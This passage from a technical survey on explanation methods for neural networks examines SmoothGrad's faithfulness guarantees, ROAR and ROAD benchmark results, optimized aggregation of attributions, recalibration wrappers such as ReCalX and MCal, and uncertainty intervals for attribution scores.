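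max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation at x ≤ ∫ (max-sensitivity of Φ at z) k(x, z) dz

If the input shifts by u, every noisy copy also shifts by u, so the averaged explanation changes by the average of the changes in the individual explanations. The size of this average change cannot exceed the average size of the individual changes. This reasoning doesn't depend on the model's output, so it has no bearing on faithfulness.

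Theorem 4.2 is about infidelity. For a perturbation I, let a(z) = IᵀΦ(f, z) be the output change that the explanation at z predicts, and let d(z) = f(z) − f(z − I) be the change the model shows there. The proof compares four quantities, each averaged over the perturbations:

- S is the infidelity of the smoothed explanation at x, the average of (mean of a(z) − d(x))².
- M is the error of the neighbours' explanations when someone applies them at x, the average of (a(z) − d(x))².
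- N is the infidelity of the neighbours' explanations at their own inputs, the average of (a(z) − d(z))².
- V is the variation in the model's response, the average of (d(z) − d(x))².

C₁ is the largest value of V/M over all inputs x, and C₂ is the largest value of S/M. C₁ is small if the model responds similarly to the perturbation throughout the neighbourhood while the explanations there have large errors. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small if those errors have different signs and cancel.

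By the definition of C₂, S ≤ C₂M. To connect M with N, write a(z) − d(z) as [a(z) − d(x)] − [d(z) − d(x)], square it, and average:

N = M − 2 × average of [a(z) − d(x)][d(z) − d(x)] + V

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average product to √(MV), which is at most √C₁ × M. Dropping V, which is never negative, leaves N ≥ M(1 − 2√C₁). Dividing by the bracket and substituting into S ≤ C₂M gives the theorem:

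S ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × N

The division is valid only if the bracket is positive, which requires C₁ < 1/4. The paper states a looser condition, C₁ ≤ 1/√2 (about 0.71), and the proof in its appendix starts from nearly the same one. For C₁ between 1/4 and 0.71, the stated bound is negative, but an average of squares cannot be. Keeping V in the proof instead of dropping it fixes the error. This gives N ≥ M(1 − √C₁)², so the factor becomes C₂/(1 − √C₁)², which is valid for every C₁ below 1.

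The theorem guarantees an improvement only when the factor in its bound is below 1, which requires C₂ < 1 − 2√C₁. For example, C₂ must be below 0.8 when C₁ = 0.01, and below 0.2 when C₁ = 0.16. Both constants are maxima over every possible input, so users cannot practically check them for a large network. Yeh and colleagues measure infidelity directly in their experiments.

A more important limit is that the theorem doesn't compare the smoothed map with the original map at x. It compares the smoothed map's infidelity with N, the average infidelity of the neighbouring maps, each tested at its own location. Yeh and colleagues say that N is usually very close to the original map's infidelity at x. But if the explanation at x is better than those around it, smoothing mixes in worse ones, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the result is as faithful as the original.

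### An input that gains and an input that loses

The function f(x) = min(x, 1) from the two-model argument is flat above x = 1 and shows both outcomes. This example smooths the gradient with Gaussian noise and uses a baseline of 0, so the perturbation removes the whole input.

At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the predicted drop is 0 instead of 1 and the infidelity is 1. With σ = 1, about 15.9% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the smoothed score is about 0.159. The predicted drop rises to 2 × 0.159 ≈ 0.317, and the infidelity falls to (1 − 0.317)² ≈ 0.47.

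At x = 0.5 the gradient is 1, which correctly predicts a drop of 0.5, so the infidelity is 0. About 30.9% of the noisy copies land on the flat part, so the smoothed score is 0.691. This score predicts a drop of 0.346, which raises the infidelity to about 0.024.

| Noise σ | Infidelity at x = 2 | Infidelity at x = 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.006 | 0.46 |
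| 1 | 0.47 | 0.024 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.040 | 0.09 |

The average improves at every step even though the result for the second input gets steadily worse, so readers of a study that reported only the average would conclude that adding more noise keeps helping.

Theorem 4.2 does not apply to either input, because V/M is above 1/4 at both. With σ = 1 and the perturbation held fixed for all neighbours, V/M is 0.52 at x = 2 and 0.66 at x = 0.5. Both values are also below 0.71, in the range where the printed bound is negative. The neighbours' average infidelity, N, is 0.88 at x = 2 and 0.014 at x = 0.5. The smoothed map's infidelity at x = 0.5 is 0.024, which is worse than both the original map's and the neighbours' average.

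These figures assume unlimited copies. With 15 noisy copies of x = 2, there is a 7.5% chance that none falls below 1, in which case SmoothGrad returns exactly 0, the same as the plain gradient.

### Why the perturbation decides the verdict

The loss at x = 0.5 depends on measuring infidelity by removal. Suppose instead that the perturbation I is normal noise with the same σ as the wrapper's. By Stein's lemma, an identity for normal variables, E[I(f(x) − f(x − I))] = σ²E[∇f(x − I)]. The left side determines the best linear prediction of the output change, so the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity is the average gradient over noisy copies, which is SmoothGrad with unlimited samples. Any other attribution φ has an infidelity higher by exactly σ²‖φ − φ_SG‖², where φ_SG is the SmoothGrad map.

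At x = 0.5 with σ = 1, the raw gradient of 1 is then about 0.095 worse than the smoothed 0.691, whereas in the removal test, with the same input and scores, it was 0.024 better. Smoothing is optimal for predicting how the output responds to noise of that size, but it may make the explanation less accurate about what happens when a feature is removed.

The result holds for the gradient but not for every base explainer. Averaging Guided Backpropagation over noisy copies does not give this optimum, because its maps are not gradients of the model. The lowest possible infidelity can also still be high, because a strongly curved function may have no good linear approximation.

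Yeh and colleagues give an example in which smoothed scores predict the effect of a large perturbation better than the gradient does. Their function of two variables behaves like a staircase, and its gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the gap between the variables grows. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that the second variable is irrelevant. But raising that variable to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Smoothing over a very wide region gives scores of about (0.5, 0.5), which predict this increase of 2. The gradient is more accurate for a small step. Raising the first variable from 20 to 20.5 raises the output by 0.5, as the gradient predicts, while the smoothed scores predict 0.25.

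Some definitions of faithfulness require an explanation to match the model's gradient, at least in sign. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) observes that a faithfulness metric from Tan and Tian (2023) is equivalent to matching the gradient if the perturbation is Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) call an attribution qualitatively faithful if each score has the same sign as the feature's true effect. They prove that for differentiable classifiers, every such attribution agrees qualitatively with the gradient. SmoothGrad can give a score with the wrong sign. If a loan model's output dips slightly around the applicant's income but rises over the wider range, the gradient is negative and the smoothed score can be positive. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give the wrong sign for every feature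 with a negative effect.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the trade-off as slightly less precise local attributions in return for much clearer maps. Subhash and colleagues warn that smoothing can reduce faithfulness drastically, though they cite Yeh and colleagues as evidence that smoothing and faithfulness need not conflict. Gan and colleagues attribute MeTFA's slight losses on traditional faithfulness metrics to the removal of non-robust features, those whose importance does not persist under noise. Removing these features may suit a user who wants a general account of the model, but if a non-robust feature decided a particular case, a faithful map should show it.

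### Measured infidelity before and after smoothing

Yeh and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet, and averaged the results over 50 images. They drew 200 copies with uniform noise of at most 0.2 per pixel. For the first row below, they left each pixel's score as a value per unit of change in that pixel and perturbed the image towards a noisy baseline. For the other rows, they multiplied the scores by the difference between image and baseline and removed random squares.

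| Images | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, per-unit scores | 4.12 → 1.84 | 2.75 → 1.52 | 4.13 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, multiplied scores | 2.38 → 1.89 | 1.88 → 1.72 | 2.38 → 1.88 |
| CIFAR-10, multiplied scores | 15.99 → 13.94 | 16.03 → 15.90 | 15.99 → 13.93 |
| ImageNet, multiplied scores | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

According to the paper's text, SmoothGrad improved both sensitivity and infidelity for every base explainer on every dataset. But in the table, at the printed precision, the infidelity of Guided Backpropagation on ImageNet stayed at 0.15 and the sensitivity of the gradient on CIFAR-10 stayed at 1.15. No average got worse, but the improvements range from more than 50% for the gradient on MNIST to less than 1% for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, and the table has no error bars.

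Before computing infidelity, Yeh and colleagues multiplied each map by the constant that minimized its infidelity. The scores therefore measure only whether a map's values have the right relative sizes and signs, not whether their overall scale is right. Because the constant can be zero, no map can score worse than an all-zero one. The table doesn't give the all-zero map's score, so readers can't tell whether 0.25 on ImageNet is good or close to the worst possible score.

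As Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, infidelity first fell and then gradually rose, while sensitivity kept falling. A user who chooses the radius only to minimize sensitivity will therefore smooth too much. In another test on MNIST, smoothing lowered the gradient's infidelity from 2.42 to 1.88 for an ordinary network, but only from 0.36 to 0.35 for one trained to resist adversarial changes to its input, because that network's gradients were already smooth and had little variation to average out.

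They also tested whether people could use the maps. They trained one model to rely on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely on the caption beside it, then asked 16 people to infer from a heatmap whether a model used the picture or the caption. Smoothing lowered the gradient's infidelity on this task from 0.55 to 0.38. People's accuracy went from 47% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. With two models and 16 people per method, that difference is one answer out of 32. An explanation optimized directly for low infidelity reached 88%.

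### Removing pixels and retraining the model

The benchmark from Hooker and colleagues, called ROAR (remove and retrain), asks how much a network can still learn once the pixels that an explanation ranks highest are gone. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network and compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
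3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better ranking, because the removed pixels held more of the information.

In the ordinary deletion test, a network's accuracy may fall simply because the network has never seen images with missing pixels. Retraining it on such images addresses this weakness. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A retrained network reached 63.53%, so most of the drop occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar. The researchers also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible importance ranking, which put those four last. The ordinary test made this ranking look useful. With retraining, accuracy stayed level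 until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

The main experiment tested 18 estimators on three image datasets, and the averaging methods used 15 noisy copies of each image. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of the 540 resulting altered datasets. The table gives accuracy (%) on Birdsnap (bird photographs) and Food-101 after removing the 90% of pixels ranked highest by each estimator. Removing 90% of pixels at random left accuracy at 38.1% on Birdsnap and 68.4% on Food-101, compared with 66.7% and 84.5% for the unaltered images.

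| Dataset and base explainer | Alone | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap, gradient | 56.1 | 65.0 | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| Birdsnap, Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 64.5 | 14.9 | 16.4 |
| Birdsnap, Guided Backpropagation | 59.8 | 47.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Food-101, gradient | 78.4 | 83.1 | 8.3 | 15.7 |
| Food-101, Integrated Gradients | 80.9 | 82.9 | 27.8 | 25.2 |
| Food-101, Guided Backpropagation | 75.7 | 69.2 | 25.0 | 23.9 |

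Plain SmoothGrad worsened the rankings of the gradient and Integrated Gradients. It improved Guided Backpropagation, but not enough to beat random removal. The squared and variance forms were far better than everything else, even though they use the same noisy gradients as SmoothGrad.

### How signs reverse the ranking

ROAR removes pixels from the highest signed score downwards. Pixels with strongly negative scores are therefore removed after pixels that have no effect on the model's output, even though the output depends heavily on them. Squaring the scores fixes this by ranking pixels by size alone. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a single map, with no averaging, made each base explainer slightly better than random. With 90% of pixels removed, the improvement for Guided Backpropagation was 8.43 percentage points. Most of the gain from SmoothGrad-Squared must therefore come from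 squaring before averaging.

The order matters because positive and negative slopes can cancel. Suppose one pixel has a slope of +1 in half the noisy copies and −1 in the other half, and another has a slope of 0.2 in all of them. SmoothGrad scores them 0 and 0.2 and ranks the second pixel first. SmoothGrad-Squared scores them 1 and 0.04, VarGrad scores them 1 and 0, and both rank the first pixel first. SmoothGrad estimates which way the output moves on average when a pixel gets brighter, SmoothGrad-Squared estimates how strongly the output reacts, and VarGrad estimates how much the reaction varies. The strength of the reaction is more useful for predicting how much worse a new network does without a pixel.

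A companion experiment by Hooker and colleagues supports this reading. They kept the top-ranked pixels, removed the rest and retrained. On Birdsnap, keeping the top 10% of pixels as ranked by SmoothGrad applied to the gradient gave 64.6% accuracy. Removing the top 90%, which leaves the bottom 10%, gave 65.0%. Keeping a random 10% gave 37% to 38%. Both ends of SmoothGrad's ranking therefore seem to hold nearly all the information, as expected if it found the important pixels and sorted them by sign. For SmoothGrad-Squared, the top 10% gave 55.3% and the bottom 10% gave 12.4%. Ranking pixels by the absolute value of the averaged score would be a fairer test of SmoothGrad, but the paper's results table doesn't include this.

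These differences explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Infidelity adds up signed scores and compares the total with a change in the output, so cancelling random fluctuations improves the result, as does a correct negative score. ROAR uses only the order of the scores and treats a correct negative score as a sign that the feature is unimportant. SmoothGrad can therefore do better on infidelity and worse on ROAR. The studies also differ in the number of copies, the type of noise and the networks.

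ROAR also differs by testing retrained models, whereas Yeh and colleagues test the model being explained. If a lender's table contained income twice and the model used only the first column, a faithful explanation would assign no importance to the second. But if the first column were removed, a retrained model would use the second and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and remove pixels at several levels to detect it. ROAR still measures where the information in the data lies, which is only indirect evidence about any particular model.

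### Class information in the shape of the mask

Rong and colleagues also objected in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) that the removed pixels form a mask whose shape can reveal the class. If the removed pixels exactly match the outline of a heron, a retrained network can learn to recognize the heron from the shape of the removed area. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) attributes this to high mutual information between the altered image and the mask, which occurs when every removed pixel is replaced with the same colour.

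Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each removed pixel with a noisy linear combination of its neighbours, so that the network cannot easily detect where the mask was. Rong and colleagues report that ROAD cuts running time by 99% compared with ROAR and gives more consistent results when the order of removal changes. ROAR can rank methods differently depending on that order. On Birdsnap, SmoothGrad looks better than SmoothGrad-Squared when the top 10% of pixels are kept (64.6% against 55.3%, where higher is better) but far worse when the top 90% are removed.

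Leakage affects some of ROAR's conclusions more than others. It raises the accuracy of the retrained network, so in the removal test it makes an explanation look worse than it is. This can happen with masks from an explainer but not with random masks, which carry no information about the class. Leakage may therefore partly explain why gradients and SmoothGrad did worse than random, and why accuracy was high at both ends of SmoothGrad's ranking. But it cannot explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad left so little accuracy, because leakage from their masks would have made their advantage look smaller than it is.

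Their advantage could also be an artifact of how the removed pixels are grouped. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the squared and variance forms tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels. A network can reconstruct a scattered pixel from its neighbours, but it cannot reconstruct a whole object this way. An explanation might therefore do well on ROAR because its scores are clustered, whether or not they are accurate. The benchmark's two controls, random pixels and an edge detector, do not test for this because neither removes one compact region.

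*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) examined the effect of such bunching by applying blurring and max-pooling (replacing each score with the largest one nearby) to finished maps. Neither operation uses the model, so neither can add information about it. ROAR's results still change under this kind of processing, and the paper's experiments suggest that ROAD's correction does not remove the sensitivity. There is a strong case that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad find image regions that matter, but it is less clear how much of their lead reflects faithfulness to the original network.

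### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Smoothed maps still do well on agreement with human annotation, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared heatmaps with outlines of skin lesions on 500 images. Averaging Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of each image nearly doubled the overlap score, from 0.061 to 0.117.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 explainers on eight pretrained networks, using 1,000 ImageNet images. One network, ResNet-50, is convolutional, and the other seven are vision transformers or hybrids, which process an image as a set of patches. The faithfulness estimate measures how well an explainer's scores for groups of pixels agree with the change in the network's output when those pixels are covered, so higher is better.

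| Network | Max-sensitivity, gradient → SmoothGrad | Faithfulness estimate, gradient → SmoothGrad | Faithfulness estimate, VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.77 → 0.24 | 0.138 → 0.107 | 0.082 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.69 → 0.70 | −0.050 → −0.034 | −0.039 |
| Swin-B | 1.24 → 0.64 | 0.159 → 0.030 | −0.040 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.89 → 0.25 | 0.228 → −0.269 | −0.249 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.12 → 0.50 | 0.307 → −0.328 | −0.208 |
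| MobileViT-v2 | 0.80 → 0.28 | 0.044 → −0.037 | 0.021 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.79 → 0.27 | 0.114 → 0.132 | 0.099 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 → 0.30 | 0.156 → 0.085 | 0.031 |

SmoothGrad was more stable on all eight networks and scored lower on faithfulness on six. On PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, its faithfulness score went from clearly positive to clearly negative, so the pixels it scored highest tended to matter less. This is weak evidence that smoothing increases stability but reduces faithfulness. Eight fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as six to two 29% of the time. Across all the methods, differences in this faithfulness score were not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.055), and Nishankar and colleagues treat the result as inconclusive. The methods also did not differ significantly on a second faithfulness metric in the benchmark (p = 0.57).

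VarGrad, one of the two clear winners on ROAR, scored below the plain gradient on seven of the eight networks. It was also less stable on five, including Swin-B, where a few extreme images raised its average max-sensitivity to 73.5. On ROAR, VarGrad had the advantage over the base explainers of ignoring signs, but this benchmark removed that advantage by taking the absolute values of every map before scoring it.

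## Adjusting explanations to improve measured faithfulness

SmoothGrad gives every noisy copy the same weight and never checks its average against the model. A wrapper can instead measure the infidelity of several candidate explanations and return the combination with the lowest infidelity. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) does this with the outputs of different explanation methods. Other wrappers do not change the explainer but correct the model outputs it uses. Both approaches query the model, so the two-model argument does not rule out a guarantee of faithfulness. However, any guarantee covers only the measure and the perturbations that the wrapper used.

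### Choosing weights for several attributions

The aggregation procedure has four steps:

1. Run k explainers on the same input, take absolute values, and divide each map by its largest score, so that all scores lie between 0 and 1.
2. Draw m random perturbations I, run the model on each altered input, and record the change in output, d = f(x) − f(x − I).
3. Find the weights ω₁, …, ωₖ, none of them negative and all summing to 1, that give the weighted average of the maps the lowest mean squared error over those m perturbations.
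4. Return that weighted average.

The procedure computes new weights for every prediction. Let eᵢ = Iᵀφᵢ − d be the error of method i on one perturbation. Because the weights sum to 1, the error of the combined map is Σ ωᵢeᵢ, and its infidelity is

Σᵢ Σⱼ ωᵢωⱼ E[eᵢeⱼ]

This is a convex quadratic function of the weights, so a standard solver finds the best weights quickly.

Yeh and colleagues give a formula for the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity, E[IIᵀ]⁻¹E[Id], the least-squares regression of the output changes on the perturbations. For the lender's model, it gives the best pair from earlier, about (0.73, 0.33). But a 224 × 224 image needs about 50,000 scores, and infinitely many maps fit 50 perturbations exactly. With seven explainers, the aggregation procedure estimates only six free weights, so it is much less likely to fit noise in a small sample, though it may miss the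 best attribution.

### Why the best weights cannot lose to a single method

For any one perturbation, the squared error of the combined map is the weighted mean of the squared errors minus their spread:

(Σ ωᵢeᵢ)² = Σ ωᵢeᵢ² − Σ ωᵢ(eᵢ − Σⱼ ωⱼeⱼ)²

Averaging over perturbations gives Theorem 4.2 of Decker and colleagues. The infidelity of a weighted average of attributions equals the weighted mean of their separate infidelities, minus a term that measures how much the methods disagree. That term is never negative, so infidelity is convex in the attribution. The theorem holds regardless of the model or the quality of the explainers, but only for measures, such as infidelity, that square the gap between a target and a linear function of the scores.

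If f(x) = x₁ + x₂ and each perturbation lowers either x₁ or x₂ by 1, with equal probability, the output always falls by 1.

| Candidates | Their infidelities | Plain average | Optimized weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 1 and 1 | (1, 1), infidelity 0 | (1, 1), infidelity 0 |
| (1, 1) and (3, −1) | 0 and 4 | (2, 0), infidelity 1 | (1, 1), infidelity 0 |
| (2, 0) and (3, −1) | 1 and 4 | (2.5, −0.5), infidelity 2.25 | (2, 0), infidelity 1 |

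In the first row, the errors have opposite signs and cancel. In the second, the plain average has lower infidelity than the candidates' mean of 2, as the theorem requires, but higher infidelity than (1, 1) alone. Optimized weights avoid this loss because they can put all the weight on the best candidate. They can't correct the error in the third row, where both candidates' values for the first feature are too high. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that a weakness common to all the methods can carry over to the result, and they recommend combining a diverse set.

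The guarantee is relative to the candidates after step 1, not the original explanations. Taking absolute values can make an explanation less faithful in a way that no weighting can fix. For f(x) = x₁ − x₂, the gradient (1, −1) has an infidelity of 0 under the same perturbations. Step 1 turns it into (1, 1). Lowering x₂ raises the output, but (1, 1) predicts a decrease, and the infidelity becomes 2.

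### What 50 perturbations can establish

The best weights for a sample of perturbations may not be the best for the whole distribution. Theorem 4.3 bounds the difference. With probability at least 1 − δ, the infidelity of the fitted combination exceeds the lowest achievable value by no more than

C√(4 ln(16k/δ)/m)

The theorem assumes that the perturbations and the squared errors are bounded. If c is the largest possible squared error of any candidate, the proof sets C to at least 5c. Decker and colleagues use k = 7 methods and m = 50 perturbations, which makes the bound at least 3.9c at 95% confidence. No weighted average can have an infidelity above c, so the bound guarantees nothing at this sample size. It would need more than 770 perturbations to guarantee anything.

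The evidence for using 50 comes from experiments that tested the fitted weights on 200 new perturbations per image. Each perturbation blurred a random 20% of the image. The table gives average infidelity on 500 ImageNet photographs for five networks, the last two of which are transformers.

| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Optimized weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 (SmoothGrad) | 2.661 | 2.390 |
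| ResNet18 | 2.916 (SmoothGrad) | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 (Grad-CAM) | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 (Grad-CAM) | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Swin-T | 0.367 (SmoothGrad) | 0.377 | 0.335 |

Optimized weights lowered infidelity by 7% to 13% compared with the best single method. On CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets, the reduction was 6% to 12%. The plain average did worse than the best single method in all nine comparisons, so averaging explainers without checking them is a poor substitute for optimizing the weights. Fitting the weights took 0.75 to 1.5 seconds per image.

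It is less clear how much of the gain comes from combining maps. For most methods, the weights covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 across images, so some of the improvement may come from picking a suitable method for each image. The natural comparison would be a wrapper that used the same 50 perturbations to pick one method per image, but the tables don't include one.

The figures also leave out errors of overall scale, because Decker and colleagues, like Yeh and colleagues, rescaled each map to its best-fitting size. Theorem 4.2 does not cover a measure that rescales every map separately. For the function x₁ + x₂, the maps (0.1, 0.1) and (1, 0) have rescaled infidelities of 0 and 0.5. The plain average of the two maps has a rescaled infidelity of 0.41, which is above the mean of their infidelities, 0.25.

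### When the test differs from the objective

The lender's model shows how the weights depend on the perturbations. Suppose the candidates are the gradient, (0.8, 0.4), and Integrated Gradients, (0.7, 0.3).

| Perturbations used for fitting | Weight on Integrated Gradients | Result | Infidelity, single removals | Infidelity, joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removals only | 0 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0 | 0.04 |
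| Single and joint, equally likely | 2/3 | (0.73, 0.33) | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| Joint removal only | 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.01 | 0 |

The middle row achieves the best possible pair for those perturbations. The first row scores perfectly on its own measure but does worse on joint removal than Integrated Gradients alone. Sampling more single removals would not help, because the sample would still contain no joint removals.

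Decker and colleagues tested for this problem on ResNet18 with seven methods, only three of which were also used for the infidelity results above. They kept the weights fitted with blurring but measured infidelity with other replacements for the removed pixels. They also ran ROAD, the deletion test with noisy interpolation. The last column below shows the drop in the network's confidence, averaged over nine removal levels from 10% to 90%, so higher is better.

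| Explanation | Infidelity, pixels set to zero | ROAD drop |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 3.14 | 6.23 |
| VarGrad | 3.18 | 9.84 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 3.21 | 9.77 |
| Plain average | 3.16 | 9.57 |
| Weights optimized for infidelity | 2.82 | 9.50 |
| Weights optimized for stability | 2.97 | 10.37 |
| Weights optimized for both | 2.83 | 10.25 |

The gain remained when zeros or the image's mean colour replaced blurring, but it disappeared on a different metric, ROAD, where the weights optimized for infidelity did worse than two of the base methods and slightly worse than the plain average. The paper correctly reports that one of its proposed versions did best in every test, but on ROAD it was the version optimized for stability.

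ROAD uses only the ranking of features, and minimizing infidelity can favour an explanation that ranks them wrongly. For f(x) = x₁ + 0.8x₂ with unit changes to one feature at a time, the candidate (2, 1.6) ranks the features correctly but its values are twice too large, while (0.9, 1) ranks them wrongly but its values are close to the correct ones. The optimizer gives all the weight to the second candidate because its infidelity is 0.025, compared with 0.82 for the first.

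The success of the stability objective on ROAD is harder to interpret, because that objective does not use the model's responses and would give full weight to a constant explainer if the set contained one. Guided Backpropagation and VarGrad were the most stable of the seven methods on ResNet18 and also the two best on ROAD, so favouring stable methods may have favoured good rankings by coincidence. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network.

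A wrapper can optimize a metric much more aggressively. *BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024) draws eight random baselines for each image, computes a map from each, and keeps the map that scores best on the chosen metric. On ResNet101, it scored 11.19 on deletion (lower is better) and 51.15 on insertion (higher is better), compared with the closest competitor's 13.18 and 48.14. But the two scores generally belong to different maps, because BEE repeats the selection for each metric. Uniform noise baselines produced the winning map 51% of the time for deletion and 26% for insertion, while baselines made by adding normal noise to the image did so 19% and 41% of the time. Because BEE selects each map using the same metric that the results table reports, its scores show that it can find a map that does well on that metric, but they are not independent evidence that the map is faithful.

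This problem extends beyond BEE. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so optimizing one gives no general guarantee about the others.

### Correcting the model's outputs before explaining them

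LIME, SHAP and other perturbation-based explainers use the model's outputs on inputs with parts missing. These inputs are often unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model may be badly calibrated on them, meaning that predictions made with 90% confidence are right much more or less than 90% of the time. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) proposes ReCalX, a wrapper that corrects the model's predicted probabilities before the explainer uses them.

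A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, the temperature, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. ReCalX groups altered inputs by the share of features removed and uses labelled validation data to fit a separate temperature for each group. The explainer then runs as usual on the corrected probabilities. The experiments used 200 validation examples, with 10 altered versions of each at every level of feature removal.

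Dividing all the logits by one positive number (the temperature) keeps their order, so the predicted class never changes, but the probabilities change and so does the explanation. Suppose a loan model gives a repayment probability of 0.9 for the full application, 0.8 with income alone, 0.3 with savings alone and 0.1 with neither. If the temperature is 1 for the full application and 2 for the rest, the last three probabilities become 0.67, 0.40 and 0.25. The table shows how the SHAP scores from the original and rescaled probabilities perform when income, savings or both are removed, with each removal equally likely.

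| SHAP computed from | Income | Savings | Infidelity to original outputs | Infidelity to corrected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original outputs | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.0017 | 0.0169 |
| Corrected outputs | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.0167 | 0.0013 |

Each explanation scores about ten times better on the outputs it came from. Recalibration made the explanation less faithful to how the deployed model responds to a missing feature. ReCalX is better suited to measuring how much information the remaining features give the model about the true label. Someone might reasonably prefer to measure that when the original outputs are mostly a reaction to unnatural grey patches.

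ReCalX improves calibration. For ResNet50 on ImageNet with removed regions set to zero, it reduced the largest calibration error at any removal level from 0.418 to 0.013. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted only on intact images, raised the error of a vision transformer from 0.262 to 0.306, while ReCalX lowered it to 0.008. On tabular data, ReCalX reduced the error by 7% to 92%.

The evidence that explanations improve is more indirect. On 200 ImageNet images, ReCalX made LIME, SHAP and single-feature removal more stable for all four networks tested, although one score improved only from 0.777 to 0.776. For tabular data, Decker and colleagues ranked features by their average SHAP scores over 1,000 examples, removed the top ones and retrained the model. On an electricity-price dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original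 one. Retraining tests measure which features carry information about the label, and ReCalX uses labels to fit its temperatures, so it should do well on this kind of test. Neither experiment checks the scores for an individual prediction against the original model's responses.

The paper also offers a theorem about individual explanations. It bounds the mean squared difference between the actual scores and those from a perfectly calibrated model by

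2 × (largest calibration error) + √(8 ln(1/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The second term does not depend on calibration at all. At 95% confidence it is 4.9, but two sets of SHAP scores computed from probabilities can't differ by more than 4 on this measure. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that better calibration brings an individual explanation closer to the ideal one.

Temperature scaling cannot correct some errors on altered inputs. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain-scan classifier that switches from "tumour" to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, even though the tumour remains visible. Their wrapper, MCal, replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where the matrix W can combine the logits of different classes. It fits W and b so that the output for a masked input matches the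 class the original model predicted for the intact one. Unlike ReCalX, MCal can change the predicted class.

On the brain scans, MCal improved the sufficiency of the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest. But MCal trains the outputs to keep the prediction when features are masked, which is what sufficiency measures. A calibrator that returned the same probabilities for every input would get a perfect sufficiency score of 0 for any set of features, even a random one. A fairer test would compare the gain for LIME and SHAP with the gain for random rankings. Sridhar and colleagues intend the recalibrated classifier to replace the original in use, and report that its accuracy is higher at every masking level. The explanations then describe the model that makes the decisions, unless a provider keeps the original and uses MCal only for explanations. In that case, the explanations can describe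 a classifier that would have decided some cases differently.

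## Attaching uncertainty intervals to attributions

Optimized weights and recalibration change an explanation's scores. A more cautious wrapper leaves the scores alone and attaches an interval to each one. The main constructions differ in what the interval should contain:

| Construction | What the interval should contain | Base explainers it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | The explainer's average score for this model and input | Any that uses random sampling |
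| Draws from a distribution over models | The score for another model from the same distribution | Any |
| GPEC, a Gaussian-process wrapper | The score at this input, as predicted from scores at other inputs | Any, but only for classifiers |
| Sets for the best possible model | The score for the model with the lowest expected error | Any in principle |

### Thirty runs of a sampling explainer

The simplest wrapper runs a sampling explainer R times on the same model and input. If a feature's scores have mean m and standard deviation s, a 95% interval for the explainer's average score is m ± t × s/√R. The multiplier t is 2.045 for 30 runs and approaches 1.96 as R grows.

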